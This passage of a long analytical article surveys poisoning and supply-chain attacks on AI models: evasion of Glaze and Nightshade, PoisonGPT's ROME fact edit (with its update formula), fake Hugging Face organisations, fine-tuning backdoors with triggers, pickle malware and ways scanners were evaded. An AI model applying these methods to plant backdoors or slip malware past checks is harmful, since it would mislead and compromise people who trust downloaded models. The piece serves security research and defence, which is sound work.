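Hönig and colleagues also let an imitator try four cleaning methods and keep whichever result the workers liked best for each prompt. For most artists, this made imitations of Glazed art at least as good as imitations of unprotected art. Part of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same votes to pick the best result and to score it. If four methods each won 40% of independent votes, always keeping the highest of the four scores would give about 62%. The figures for noisy upscaling alone are more reliable, and they show that Glaze still made imitations slightly worse.

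The two groups also used different judges. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that might discredit the tools, so they used online workers instead. Artists may notice faults that online workers miss. But online workers are probably closer to typical customers, who decide whether to buy a cheap imitation instead of commissioning the artist.

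### The Chicago group's reply

Hönig and colleagues shared their results before publication with the Glaze Project, as the Chicago team is called, and the team released Glaze 2.1 in response. The team first tested noisy upscaling with its own version of the method. It later added tests with the attackers' code and acknowledged that this code produced better images. The team maintains that Glaze 2.1 gives stronger protection than earlier versions and that the attack's effect varies considerably between artists and styles. In its list of known attacks, it accepts that noisy upscaling had significant results against version 1.1.

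Hönig and colleagues found similar variation. Some artists kept much more protection than others, often because the model imitated them badly in the first place. The researchers argue that an average offers an individual artist little reassurance, since artists cannot find out from Glaze how exposed they are.

They also argue more generally that timing favors the imitator. The artist has to choose a protection before posting, while the imitator can download the picture, wait for a better cleaning method and try again. Updating Glaze protects only new pictures, and web archives may keep the old copies even if the artist replaces them. An imitator needs only about 20 pictures, so an established artist has probably already posted enough. The Chicago group's test with mostly unaltered art gave a better result for artists, but an imitator who could tell the old pictures from the new would use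 only the old.

Even weak protection may deter imitators who won't bother to remove it, and there may be many of them. The danger is that artists who trust the tool will post work they would otherwise have kept private.

### LightShed

A company with billions of pictures would waste effort by cleaning them all, but it could look for the altered ones. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a detector for this in *LightShed*. Anyone can run Glaze or Nightshade on ordinary pictures, so researchers can make as many examples of the changes as they want. LightShed learns the characteristic pattern of the changes, detects it in new pictures and removes it.

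LightShed identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged none of the clean ones. If it did as well on pictures from the web, only one poisoned picture in 5,000 would get through, and artists would have to publish 500,000 poisoned pictures of the same concept for 100 to reach the model. False alarms would not be a serious problem either. A company that wrongly discarded 0.01% of a billion clean pictures would lose 100,000, probably too few to matter.

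Pictures on the web may be harder to classify than test pictures, because websites compress and resize them. The Chicago team could also change how its tools alter pictures, and a detector trained on the old pattern might miss the new one. The LightShed researchers report that one LightShed model can recognise pictures from several tools, which suggests that it would not always need retraining from scratch.

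Removal is worse for the artist than detection. If a company detects a Nightshade picture and discards it, the model doesn't learn from the artist's work, which is close to what the artist wanted, but if the company removes the change and trains on the picture anyway, the artist has gained nothing. In a University of Cambridge statement, Foerster warned that artists who use such tools still risk having companies train on their work without consent. Her colleague Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi presents the research as a way to develop better defences with artists, and the team gives its code only to researchers who ask for it.

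A newer study suggests that specialised tools may not be necessary. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports eight case studies in which ordinary models that turn one image into another removed the protection of six schemes. The researchers expect the problem to get worse as these models improve. Companies build such models for editing pictures and have good reason to keep improving them, while the protections on pictures already posted do not change.

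### Whether any commercial model has been damaged

The Nightshade experiments used models that the researchers could train themselves, so they do not show that any company's model has been damaged. In the closest thing to a commercial test, Shan, Cryan and colleagues tried Glaze against an online service that fine-tunes a model on pictures a customer uploads, and found that the protection worked well. But the service made that model just for their test, and nothing suggests that its other customers got worse images.

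Bad images from a commercial generator would be weak evidence of a Nightshade attack on their own, because generators often make mistakes with uncommon subjects and a company may change its training data, filters or model design between versions. An attack should have a more specific effect, shifting images of one concept and closely related ones toward a particular decoy while leaving unrelated concepts unchanged.

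A company could use its own records to check whether altered pictures had damaged its model. It could run a detector over its training pictures, count the altered ones for each concept, and compare models trained with and without them, as one would to test the effect of the Pravda pages. If the models differed only on the heavily poisoned concepts, that would be good evidence of damage. The company might not want to announce this, since the news would encourage more artists to use the tool.

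Artists could also run a test from outside the company. A group could choose several rare subjects, assign each a decoy, and give the list to someone independent before posting a few hundred altered pictures of each subject. For comparison, they would post no altered pictures of a similar set of subjects. When a company released a new model, the artists could prompt it to draw all the subjects and have people who had not seen the list look for the decoys. If the decoys appeared only in the poisoned subjects, chance or an ordinary fault would be an unlikely explanation. If they didn't appear, the artists would not know whether the company had filtered out their pictures, cleaned them or never collected them.

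## PoisonGPT: an edited model under a near-copy of a trusted name

In 2023 Mithril Security, a company developing a tool to prove where models come from, used upload access to publish a model it had already altered, whereas an artist who uses Nightshade has to wait for a company to collect the altered pictures. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI". When asked who first set foot on the moon, the model answered Yuri Gagarin.

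Huynh and Hardouin imagined a school building a history tutor on the model. A careful school would test the model first, so they ran the original and edited versions through ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell hateful statements about minority groups from harmless ones. The two versions differed by only 0.1% in accuracy. Huynh and Hardouin argue that if the original passed a safety threshold, the edited copy would have passed it too.

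As with the stop-sign backdoor, the test didn't include the inputs that the change affected. ToxiGen was also a particularly easy test for PoisonGPT to pass because it has nothing to do with the history of space travel. A model with a hundred false facts might have scored about the same.

### The response from Hugging Face

People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Neither Vice nor Mithril gave the upload date, so it is unclear how long the model was available. Huynh told Vice that the downloaders probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that it was very unlikely anyone had left out the "h" by accident. He is probably right, but this undercuts his article's warning that anyone looking for a language model could end up with a malicious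 one.

The fake page also carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, though it didn't mention the false fact. A real attacker would have left the warning out, so the upload gives little idea of how many people a misspelled name would fool. Huynh and Hardouin considered the impersonation easy to defend against, because it relied on a user's mistake and Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name.

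Mithril says that Hugging Face disabled the repository because Mithril had publicly admitted the model was malicious, so the episode doesn't show whether Hugging Face would have found the edit on its own. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Vice that intentionally deceptive content broke the site's rules. She agreed that current ways of examining models can miss important behaviour, but also described Mithril's framing as an advertisement. Mithril was promoting a remedy called AICert, a product that would cryptographically tie a model to its training data and code. Huynh said that his company had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned that it would upload the model.

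### How ROME rewrites a fact

Huynh and Hardouin made the change with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where a language model stores facts, Meng and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states (the numbers each layer produced). They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the subject, "The Space Needle", which often spoiled the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restoring one original state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer.

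Across 1,000 facts in the model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, the feed-forward parts mattered much more than attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers act like a lookup table that takes in a subject and returns facts about it.

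ROME edits one of these tables. The table is a matrix W that turns a key k, a list of numbers representing the subject, into a value v, a list of numbers representing what the model recalls about it. An edit has three steps:

1. The program runs the subject, here "first man who landed on the moon", through the model after 50 short random passages. It averages the numbers at the chosen layer to get k.
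2. It searches for the v that makes the model most likely to continue with "Yuri Gagarin". A penalty discourages any v that changes how the model would complete a general description of the subject.
3. It changes W so that k produces v:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C records which keys are common in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. Including C reduces the edit's effect on other facts in the same layer. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v, so the layer returns exactly the new value for that key.

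For example, if a layer is two-dimensional and W and C are both the identity matrix, the original layer returns every key unchanged. With k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2), (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is 1 and L is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). The new layer sends any key (a, b) to (0, 2a + b).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
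| (0.1, 1) | (0.1, 1) | (0, 1.2) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) |

### Whether the edit changes other answers

The key (0, 1) doesn't overlap with the target, so its value stays the same. The last two keys do overlap with it, so their values change, although nobody meant to edit them. For any other key q, the edit changes the layer's output by L times (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, which is zero only if the keys don't overlap in this sense. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to keep subjects apart, but related subjects may still have similar keys.

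The attacker needs some of this spillover, because the false answer should also appear when a student asks about "the first person on the moon". But the key for "the second man who landed on the moon" is probably similar too, and a model that also replaced Buzz Aldrin with Gagarin would be easier to catch.

The edit may also miss questions it should affect. A question about what Neil Armstrong did has a different subject and therefore a different key, so the edited model might still reply that he was the first man on the moon. A student who asked both questions would then get contradictory answers.

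ROME did well in its designers' own tests. On 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after an edit, up from 22.2% before. Meng and colleagues checked for spillover using unrelated facts, which is a weak test, but they also built a harder set of false statements. They report that on this set, ROME's edits carried over to other wordings and stayed specific to the subject, whereas earlier methods fell short on one or the other.

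That is good evidence that ROME can be fairly precise, but it doesn't justify Huynh and Hardouin's claim that their model was accurate on every prompt except the target. They published no scores for neighbouring facts. A few dozen questions about astronauts and the Apollo programme would have been a more useful check than ToxiGen.

### Fake organisation accounts

An attacker may not need a misspelled name to get people to trust an altered model. Adrian Wood, a security tester who writes online as 5stars217, had more success registering the names of companies on Hugging Face. He explains in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024) that any user could create an organisation there under any unused name, even without an email address at the company's domain. The user could then invite the company's employees, who would receive an official-looking email from Hugging Face. Some employees found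 the organisation on their own and asked to join. Wood calls this "organization confusion" and considers it the most effective way he has found to get malicious models in front of people.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes the exercise as a case study. According to a copy at Prompt Risk DB, employees of the targeted company joined the fake organisation and uploaded private models to it. Wood had started with upload access, but because he owned the organisation's account, he could also read and change the models they uploaded.

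Wood then hid malware in one of the models and uploaded it again. He also showed that EasyEdit, a free tool for editing facts in language models, could put false facts into Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta. The case study mentions harm from false facts only as a possibility, so it is not evidence that the company ever used a model with altered facts.

Hugging Face lets an organisation verify its identity by proving that it controls a web domain. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations, or about 3%, were verified. A missing verification badge was therefore poor evidence that an account was fake. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* adds that a program downloading a model by name gets no indication of whether the organisation is verified.

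Protect AI, which sells a model scanner, also found accounts using the names of Facebook, Visa, 23andMe and other companies. Several hosted malicious code, but Protect AI reported no altered weights. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has warned that attackers can also register account names that their previous owners abandoned.

Wood suggested that Hugging Face require anyone creating a company's organisation to have an email address at that company's domain. He also wanted invitations to show which user sent them. The first change would stop most outsiders from registering a company's exact name, but it wouldn't prevent a near-copy such as "EleuterAI", because no company has that name.

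### Counting look-alike names

Software registries can search for near-copies by calculating the Levenshtein distance between two names, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The distance between "EleuterAI" and "EleutherAI" is 1. But the distance between "Llama-2-7b" and "Llama-2-70b" is also 1, and both are genuine Meta models of different sizes.

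*I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that such small differences are a normal part of model names, which carry more information than the names of ordinary software packages. A count of look-alike models will therefore include many legitimate ones. It may also miss a fake whose name follows the usual conventions, such as a famous name with a plausible version number added.

The same paper warned of typosquatting, the registration of misspelled names to catch careless users, but had no incident involving models to cite. Criminals have since used the technique to spread malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release that appeared in May 2026.

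Even a count of uploads containing malicious code can overstate the number of real attacks. In 2024 Wood recognised some of his own test payloads in articles about malicious models on Hugging Face. He thought many of the malicious packages there came from people testing security or looking for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws.

### Ten poisoned examples for under $100

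In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, tried making an open model write dangerous code. According to Digital Trends, which cites The Register, she first fine-tuned a model to change its JavaScript coding conventions even when a user explicitly told it not to. She then used just ten poisoned examples to train a model to write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on someone else's computer. The process cost less than $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

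Paxton-Fear started with a finished model and chose everything in the additional training. Her figure of ten is therefore not directly comparable to the 250 documents in the experiment by Anthropic and its partners, which were mixed into billions of tokens of ordinary text. Her result doesn't mean that someone could publish ten web pages and expect a future model to learn from them.

It is also unclear whether she made a backdoor in the strict sense. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes her calling it a real backdoor, but Digital Trends describes no trigger. A model that writes vulnerable code for everyone, without a trigger, is dangerous, but an ordinary code review has a fair chance of exposing it.

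Two other demonstrations had clear triggers. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Patrik Mada describes altering five open-weight models with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. The models added a malicious payload whenever he asked for a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and behaved normally on every other task he tried. AISLE is a security company, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Mithril and Semgrep do.

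*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a backdoor triggered by the sender's address. A model that checked emails for fraud classified any email from the attacker's domain as safe, however malicious it was. Planting a reliable backdoor took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

Semgrep's researchers argue, according to Dir.bg, that people can hardly predict a model's behaviour even when its weights are public. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a maliciously fine-tuned copy is a new file with a new hash, so anyone whose software accepts only the original file is unaffected. Checking the hash would have protected the imaginary school from PoisonGPT, as long as the school took the hash from EleutherAI's real page. It is much less useful to people who want a modified model.

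### Altered weights on public hubs

Many people knowingly download edited models. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues found more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that their weights were altered to stop them refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Comparing hashes would show that such a model differs from the original, but its users already know that. An attacker who removes a model's refusals could also add a backdoor, and wouldn't need to imitate a trusted name because people would download the model for its lack of refusals.

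No malicious upload has been publicly confirmed to have done its harm through altered weights. The ones that Protect AI found under borrowed names relied on malicious code. The lack of confirmed cases may partly reflect what security companies look for, since their scanners detect such code but not learned backdoors. To confirm a case, an investigator would have to find the trigger and then show that the uploader planted it deliberately, because a model may also write insecure code if its owner fine-tuned it on bad examples.

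Criminals may also have had little use for altered weights so far. Malware in a model file can steal passwords as soon as someone loads the model, but a backdoor in the weights does nothing until the victim uses the model and the trigger appears. The attacker may never learn whether either has happened.

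## Model files that run malware when loaded

The malicious uploads that security companies have found on Hugging Face contain ordinary malware, and most use a file format called pickle. The uploaders needed only upload access.

### How opening a pickle file can run a program

Pickle is part of Python, the programming language most machine-learning developers use. It saves an object from a running program to a file so that another program can rebuild it later. The file is a list of instructions, which Python follows in order. Most are harmless, such as creating a number or adding it to a list. But one kind makes Python call a function named in the file, because some objects can only be rebuilt that way. The file can name almost any function on the computer, including one that passes a command to the operating system. The command then runs when someone opens the file, before they have used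 the model.

PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, normally saves a model as a pickle file inside a ZIP archive. Users could not always avoid pickle. According to Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value*, Mistral 7B, a popular language model, was available on Hugging Face only in this format for several months.

PyTorch also has a restricted setting that accepts arrays of numbers and a few simple data types but refuses other functions. This setting loads only the weights, so the user has to get the network's design from somewhere else (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*). Unrestricted loading can restore the whole model at once, which is convenient for both honest users and attackers.

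Many malicious models open a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's and runs the commands it receives. Firewalls usually block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones, so a reverse shell often gets through.

### JFrog's hundred models

The software-security company JFrog published an early count of these uploads in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* in early 2024. It had found about 100 malicious models, and said that the figure excluded false positives and covered only models with "real, harmful payloads". But it also said that most of the "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers and bug-bounty hunters to show that they could run code, such as one that opened the calculator on a Mac. These statements seem incompatible if they describe the same models. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*,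 about 20% of the flagged models opened a reverse shell, so perhaps 20 of them could have given someone control of a computer.

JFrog looked most closely at goober2, a PyTorch model from a new user called baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network. After goober2 disappeared, JFrog found the same code in other models, with different addresses. One came from a user called star23, who warned people in the model's description not to download it. JFrog concluded that the authors might be researchers or AI practitioners, but said that responsible researchers don't publish working malware that connects to a real server.

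There is little evidence that the models harmed anyone. Users reported another of star23's models as dangerous. JFrog took this as a sign that it had harmed them, but they could equally have noticed the malicious code before loading the model. JFrog also set up a decoy computer with fake passwords and data science tools, and connected it to the attacker's server. The connection ended after a day without anyone sending a command. The attacker might have been a researcher who only wanted proof that the code worked, or a criminal who recognised the decoy.

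### Protect AI's scan and the false 23andMe model

Protect AI scanned more than 400,000 models on Hugging Face and found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. Its "unsafe" label doesn't prevent a download, and Protect AI points out that the label isn't shown when a program downloads a model automatically.

A model that can run code isn't necessarily malicious. Some of the 3,354 were probably harmless models in a risky format, and one repository, called "evil_test", was probably a test. A stronger example of a malicious model was sentimentcheck, made with Keras, another machine-learning library. Keras models can include a Lambda layer, which holds Python code that runs as part of the network. The Lambda layer in sentimentcheck contacted an address on Amazon's cloud, downloaded a program and ran it.

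By October 2024, coverage was describing Protect AI's finding in more alarming terms. OODA Loop, relaying a Forbes article, reported that the company had found over 3,000 "malicious files". These were very likely the 3,354 models that could run code.

The same article described a model falsely presented as coming from the genetic-testing company 23andMe. Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, said the model had been downloaded thousands of times before anyone spotted it. Its hidden code searched for Amazon Web Services passwords, which a thief could use to run programs at the victim's expense. Hugging Face deleted the model after learning of the risk.

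This looks more like crime than a model that opens a calculator does. But the account comes from the head of a company that sells scanners, and he or she identifies no victims. A researcher could also have used the fake company name, since Wood used fake company accounts in his own security tests.

Later totals are even harder to interpret. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The company's scanner treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the author intended. This rule is sensible for deciding what to block, but it makes the total almost useless as a count of attacks. The Next Web (2026) nevertheless cited the figure as evidence that a problem with "models containing hidden backdoors" had grown.

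### Two broken files that passed the scanner

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models that opened reverse shells but that Hugging Face had not flagged. The hub's scanner, Picklescan, reads a pickle file without running it and looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. It had trouble with these files because the uploader had compressed them in the 7z format instead of the usual ZIP, and because the pickle instructions contained an error shortly after the malicious part.

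Picklescan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, so an error in the file stopped the scan. Python runs the file's instructions as it reads them, so a malicious command placed before the error still runs.

ReversingLabs tested this with its own file, which wrote a line of text to the disk when opened. Picklescan gave the expected warning. The researchers then inserted a single faulty byte just before the end of the file. Picklescan now reported an error but no dangerous function, while opening the file still wrote the text.

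The 7z compression also meant that PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open the models. A victim would have had to unpack the files first, so accidental infections were unlikely. ReversingLabs thought the models looked "more like a proof-of-concept", and neither imitated a well-known model. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* adds that one was called "ballr7", a name similar to those JFrog had found. Judging by screenshots, the models had been online for more than eight months. Perhaps one person was testing the scanner throughout this period, though similar names are weak evidence of that.

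Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. Picklescan still had a more basic weakness because it relied on a list of dangerous functions, and researchers at the security company Checkmarx had already found functions missing from the list that could run code.

### A Qwen2 model with no weights

On 27 March 2026, a user called NoSpaceAvailable uploaded a file to Hugging Face labelled as a version of Qwen2, a family of open language models. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), a model of the stated design would need about 300 megabytes of weights. The file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained no weights, only a command to open a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore.

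The uploader had packed the file in TAR, an older format that PyTorch can still read but the scanners could not. Researchers had already published this evasion method, and the people who found the false model believe this was its first use outside a laboratory. When they reported the model on 30 March, every scanner on the page showed either "No issue" or "Queued". Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says a scan can take up to a few minutes, so one still queued two days after the last upload had probably stalled. Comparing the file's size with the claimed design would have exposed the fake immediately.

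The model had 108 downloads, but there is no report that anyone lost control of a computer. The uploader's organisation was called LQCTestingSpace, which suggests a test. The upload history contains 12 entries over two days. The advisory interprets these as an attacker improving the malware, but a researcher trying to get past the scanners would leave the same history.

### The fake OpenAI release

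The Open-OSS/privacy-filter repository is much harder to explain as research. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it copied the model card (the description on a model's page) of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run one of two scripts.

The attack used a Python script and did not depend on pickle. The script printed fake training output to look like a normal loading program, then fetched a command from a public website where anyone can post text. This let the attackers change the malware without touching the repository. On Windows, the command eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and files, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently.

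The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, a security company that found the malware on 7 May, believes the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits.

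Some of these accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script on 24 April. Several were named after popular models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. HiddenLayer found that one of the attackers' servers had distributed malware linked to a separate campaign against JavaScript developers. The stolen data, fake popularity and reused servers suggest that the attackers were organised criminals. There were probably some real victims, but HiddenLayer doesn't say how many, and 244,000 is certainly a poor estimate.

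### Watching what a model does

Scanners that look for dangerous functions can miss them when they are hidden in a new way, and they also flag many harmless models. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes an alternative called ModelShield, which loads and runs each model on an isolated machine. It records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to the network.

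Loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of these calls. ModelShield therefore marks each call with the step that caused it, such as loading the model or using it to generate an answer, and tracks any other programs the model starts. It then compares the calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. A pattern usually requires several connected steps. For example, reading a private key counts as a match only if it is followed by sending a similar amount of data to an outside server.

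Ali and Case tested ModelShield and several existing scanners on a published collection of 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones.

| Tool | Malicious models caught | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| ModelScan | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PickleScan | 79 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelAudit | 82 of 84 | 91 of 252 |

ModelShield missed 37 models, but 23 of them ran without doing anything harmful. Sixteen only printed text, and others wrote files with names such as "YOUAREHACKED.txt". Most of the other 14 needed Windows or missing software, or failed because of mistakes in their own code. It is reasonable not to call a printed message an attack, but these results also mean that more than a quarter of a research collection of "malicious" models did no harm when run.

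The researchers next scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models among the 105,000 on Hugging Face, and none among the 30,000 on ModelScope or the 10,000 on Kaggle, two other hubs. ModelScope would have had about 12 at Hugging Face's rate, so attackers and testers seem to prefer Hugging Face.

Of those 41 models, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. ModelShield detected all of them, but only because the set consisted of models it had detected. A fairer comparison used 10,000 of the models. The other scanners flagged 565 of these, and manual inspection confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. The sample is tiny, but this is probably a better guide to ModelShield's performance than 41 out of 41. The other 557 flags were false alarms, which explains why raw scanner totals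 are so high.

Ali and Case classify only two of the 41 as real-world malware. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164, again including two pieces of real-world malware.

| Model | Disguise | What it did | When ModelShield found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| lqc_model | Qwen2 | Opened a reverse shell | After three days, with 108 downloads |
| test-lora-weights | Weights for adapting another model | Sent details of the computer and its users to outside servers | During the first scan |
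| minilm-finetuned | MiniLM, a small language model | Started command shells | Within an hour, with 126 downloads |
| aaaadsdf | Llama | Searched the command history for passwords and opened a reverse shell | After three hours |

That is four in about 329,000 models. The other 142 ran suspicious code, but Ali and Case use "malicious" broadly. One of their patterns covers a model whose hidden command only created an empty file or updated a file's date.

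None of the four models has a confirmed victim. Automated programs probably made most of the 126 downloads that one model received in its first hour, since an unknown model is unlikely to attract that many people so quickly. They may also have made many of the fake Qwen2 model's 108 downloads. Researchers may have written some of the four, especially the two with "test" in the name of the model or its account, but searching a stranger's command history for passwords is harder to justify as research.

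The broad counts agree fairly well when they exclude models that are merely able to run code. The first ModelShield scan of Hugging Face found that 0.04% of models were malicious. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog count of 400 in over a million, also about 0.04%. An earlier study cited by Ali and Case found 91 in 705,000, or 0.01%. By comparison, the 3,354 models Protect AI counted were about 0.8% of those it scanned.

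ModelShield can also miss malware. It runs on Linux, so it doesn't catch malware made for Windows, and it can't detect code that waits for a particular input or date. It loads model files, but the fake OpenAI release put its malware in a separate script. The six anthfu repositories appeared during the first scan, but neither of the two pieces of malware the scan found came from them. One copy of ModelShield can check about 4,900 models a day, so it would take more than a year to check the 2.1 million that Digregorio and colleagues counted on Hugging Face, but the company could shorten that by running many copies.

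### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face developed safetensors to store a model's weights without pickle. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of how to arrange them. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so opening a safetensors file can't run a command the way opening a pickle file can. A user who accepted only safetensors files would have avoided goober2, ballr7 and the fake Qwen2 model.

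This would not have helped anyone who followed the instructions in the fake OpenAI release, because the malware was in a script beside the model. GGUF, another format for weights, would not have helped either. Several of anthfu's repositories had GGUF in their names, and attackers can also exploit the chat template that a GGUF file carries.

Besides its weights, a model needs a program that defines the network, and people who publish unusual models often include that program in the repository. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to refuse to run it unless the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. In 2026 the security company Zafran found ways around this check in diffusers, a library for image generators with about seven million downloads a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes the flaws.

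The check and the loading of code happened at different points, so their results could differ for the same repository. In one case, the user hadn't asked for a custom program, which the library represented with Python's empty value, "None". The loader turned that value into a filename, "None.py", and ran any file with that name that an attacker had put in the repository. The check followed a different code path and didn't detect the file.

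Another flaw depended on timing. The library made two requests to the hub, but its check used only the response to the first. An attacker who changed the repository between the requests could get the library to run unchecked code. Split-view poisoning exploits a similar gap, because a dataset's maintainer approves one picture and later users download another.

Zafran measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, and the attack works only on a user's first download. If a model has d first downloads a day, spread evenly, a single well-hidden change should catch about this many users:

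expected victims = d × 0.3 / 86,400

Here 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. For a model with 100,000 first downloads a day, the result is 0.35, so an attacker would need about three changes to catch one person. For a model with 1,000, the attacker would need nearly 300. The attacker would also need to control a popular repository, which upload access alone doesn't provide.

Hugging Face released a corrected version of diffusers on 1 May 2026, moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. These findings are demonstrations, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions no attack that exploited the flaws. Both flaws can be exploited whatever format the weights are in, because the malicious code is in another file.

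Formats that describe a whole model carry further security risks. Digregorio and colleagues examined loading methods that their makers promote as secure and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code. Some were in Keras's "safe mode", which is meant to block untrusted code. These methods mostly store the model as data, but they still have to rebuild its functions and layers, and mistakes in that process can let an attacker run code. Safetensors avoids much of this risk because it stores less of the model.

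Converting a pickle model to safetensors can create a different risk. The Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* relays HiddenLayer's finding that an attacker could take over Hugging Face's conversion service and hijack the models that users submitted. The attacker could alter the weights before saving them. The resulting file would be safe to open but could still contain a learned backdoor, because safetensors stores whatever weights it is given.

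### Whether malware in a model file is poisoning

One way to classify these cases is by whether the attack would still work with random or missing weights. The false Qwen2 model had no weights, and its reverse shell didn't need any. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files that downloaded VShell, a remote-control program. Two of those files were only 495 bytes long. One of the files fetched its malware from the Hugging Face account that hosted it, so the uploader may have been using the hub partly as free storage for malware.

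These attackers exploited people's trust in models but did not need to change what a network computed, so their files are malware rather than poisoned models.

The Lambda layer in sentimentcheck is harder to classify because its code ran as part of the network. In the first ModelShield scan, 19 of the 41 models also acted only when somebody used them, after loading. Such code would be a backdoor, though not a learned one, if it changed the model's answers whenever a trigger appeared. The code in sentimentcheck instead downloaded and ran a program, so it is better classed as malware.

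Some of the confusion comes from the word "backdoor", which in computer security has long meant a hidden way into a computer. JFrog used it in this sense in the title of its report on goober2. Trend Micro mixes the two meanings more seriously by describing backdoors that lie dormant in a model until a trigger appears, then citing JFrog's 400 models with malicious code to show that the risk is real. Those models show that people upload malware, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone uploads a learned backdoor.

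The distinction also affects what a victim should do. Replacing the model is enough to remove a learned backdoor, but it would do almost nothing for someone who ran the fake OpenAI release. That person has to assume that the attackers already have their passwords, and HiddenLayer advises wiping the computer and then changing every password stored on it.

Malware can still lead to poisoning later. A program that steals a developer's login cookies may give the attacker write access to the developer's models, and a reverse shell on a training computer may give access to the data and weights. No public report has traced a poisoned model to one of these uploads.

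## The poisoned chat templates of November 2026

In November 2026 two accounts on Hugging Face published models with hidden instructions in their chat templates, the small programs that format a conversation for the model. Unlike malicious pickle files, these models did no harm when opened, because the attack depended on what the model wrote afterwards. The attackers again needed only upload access.

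### What a GGUF file contains

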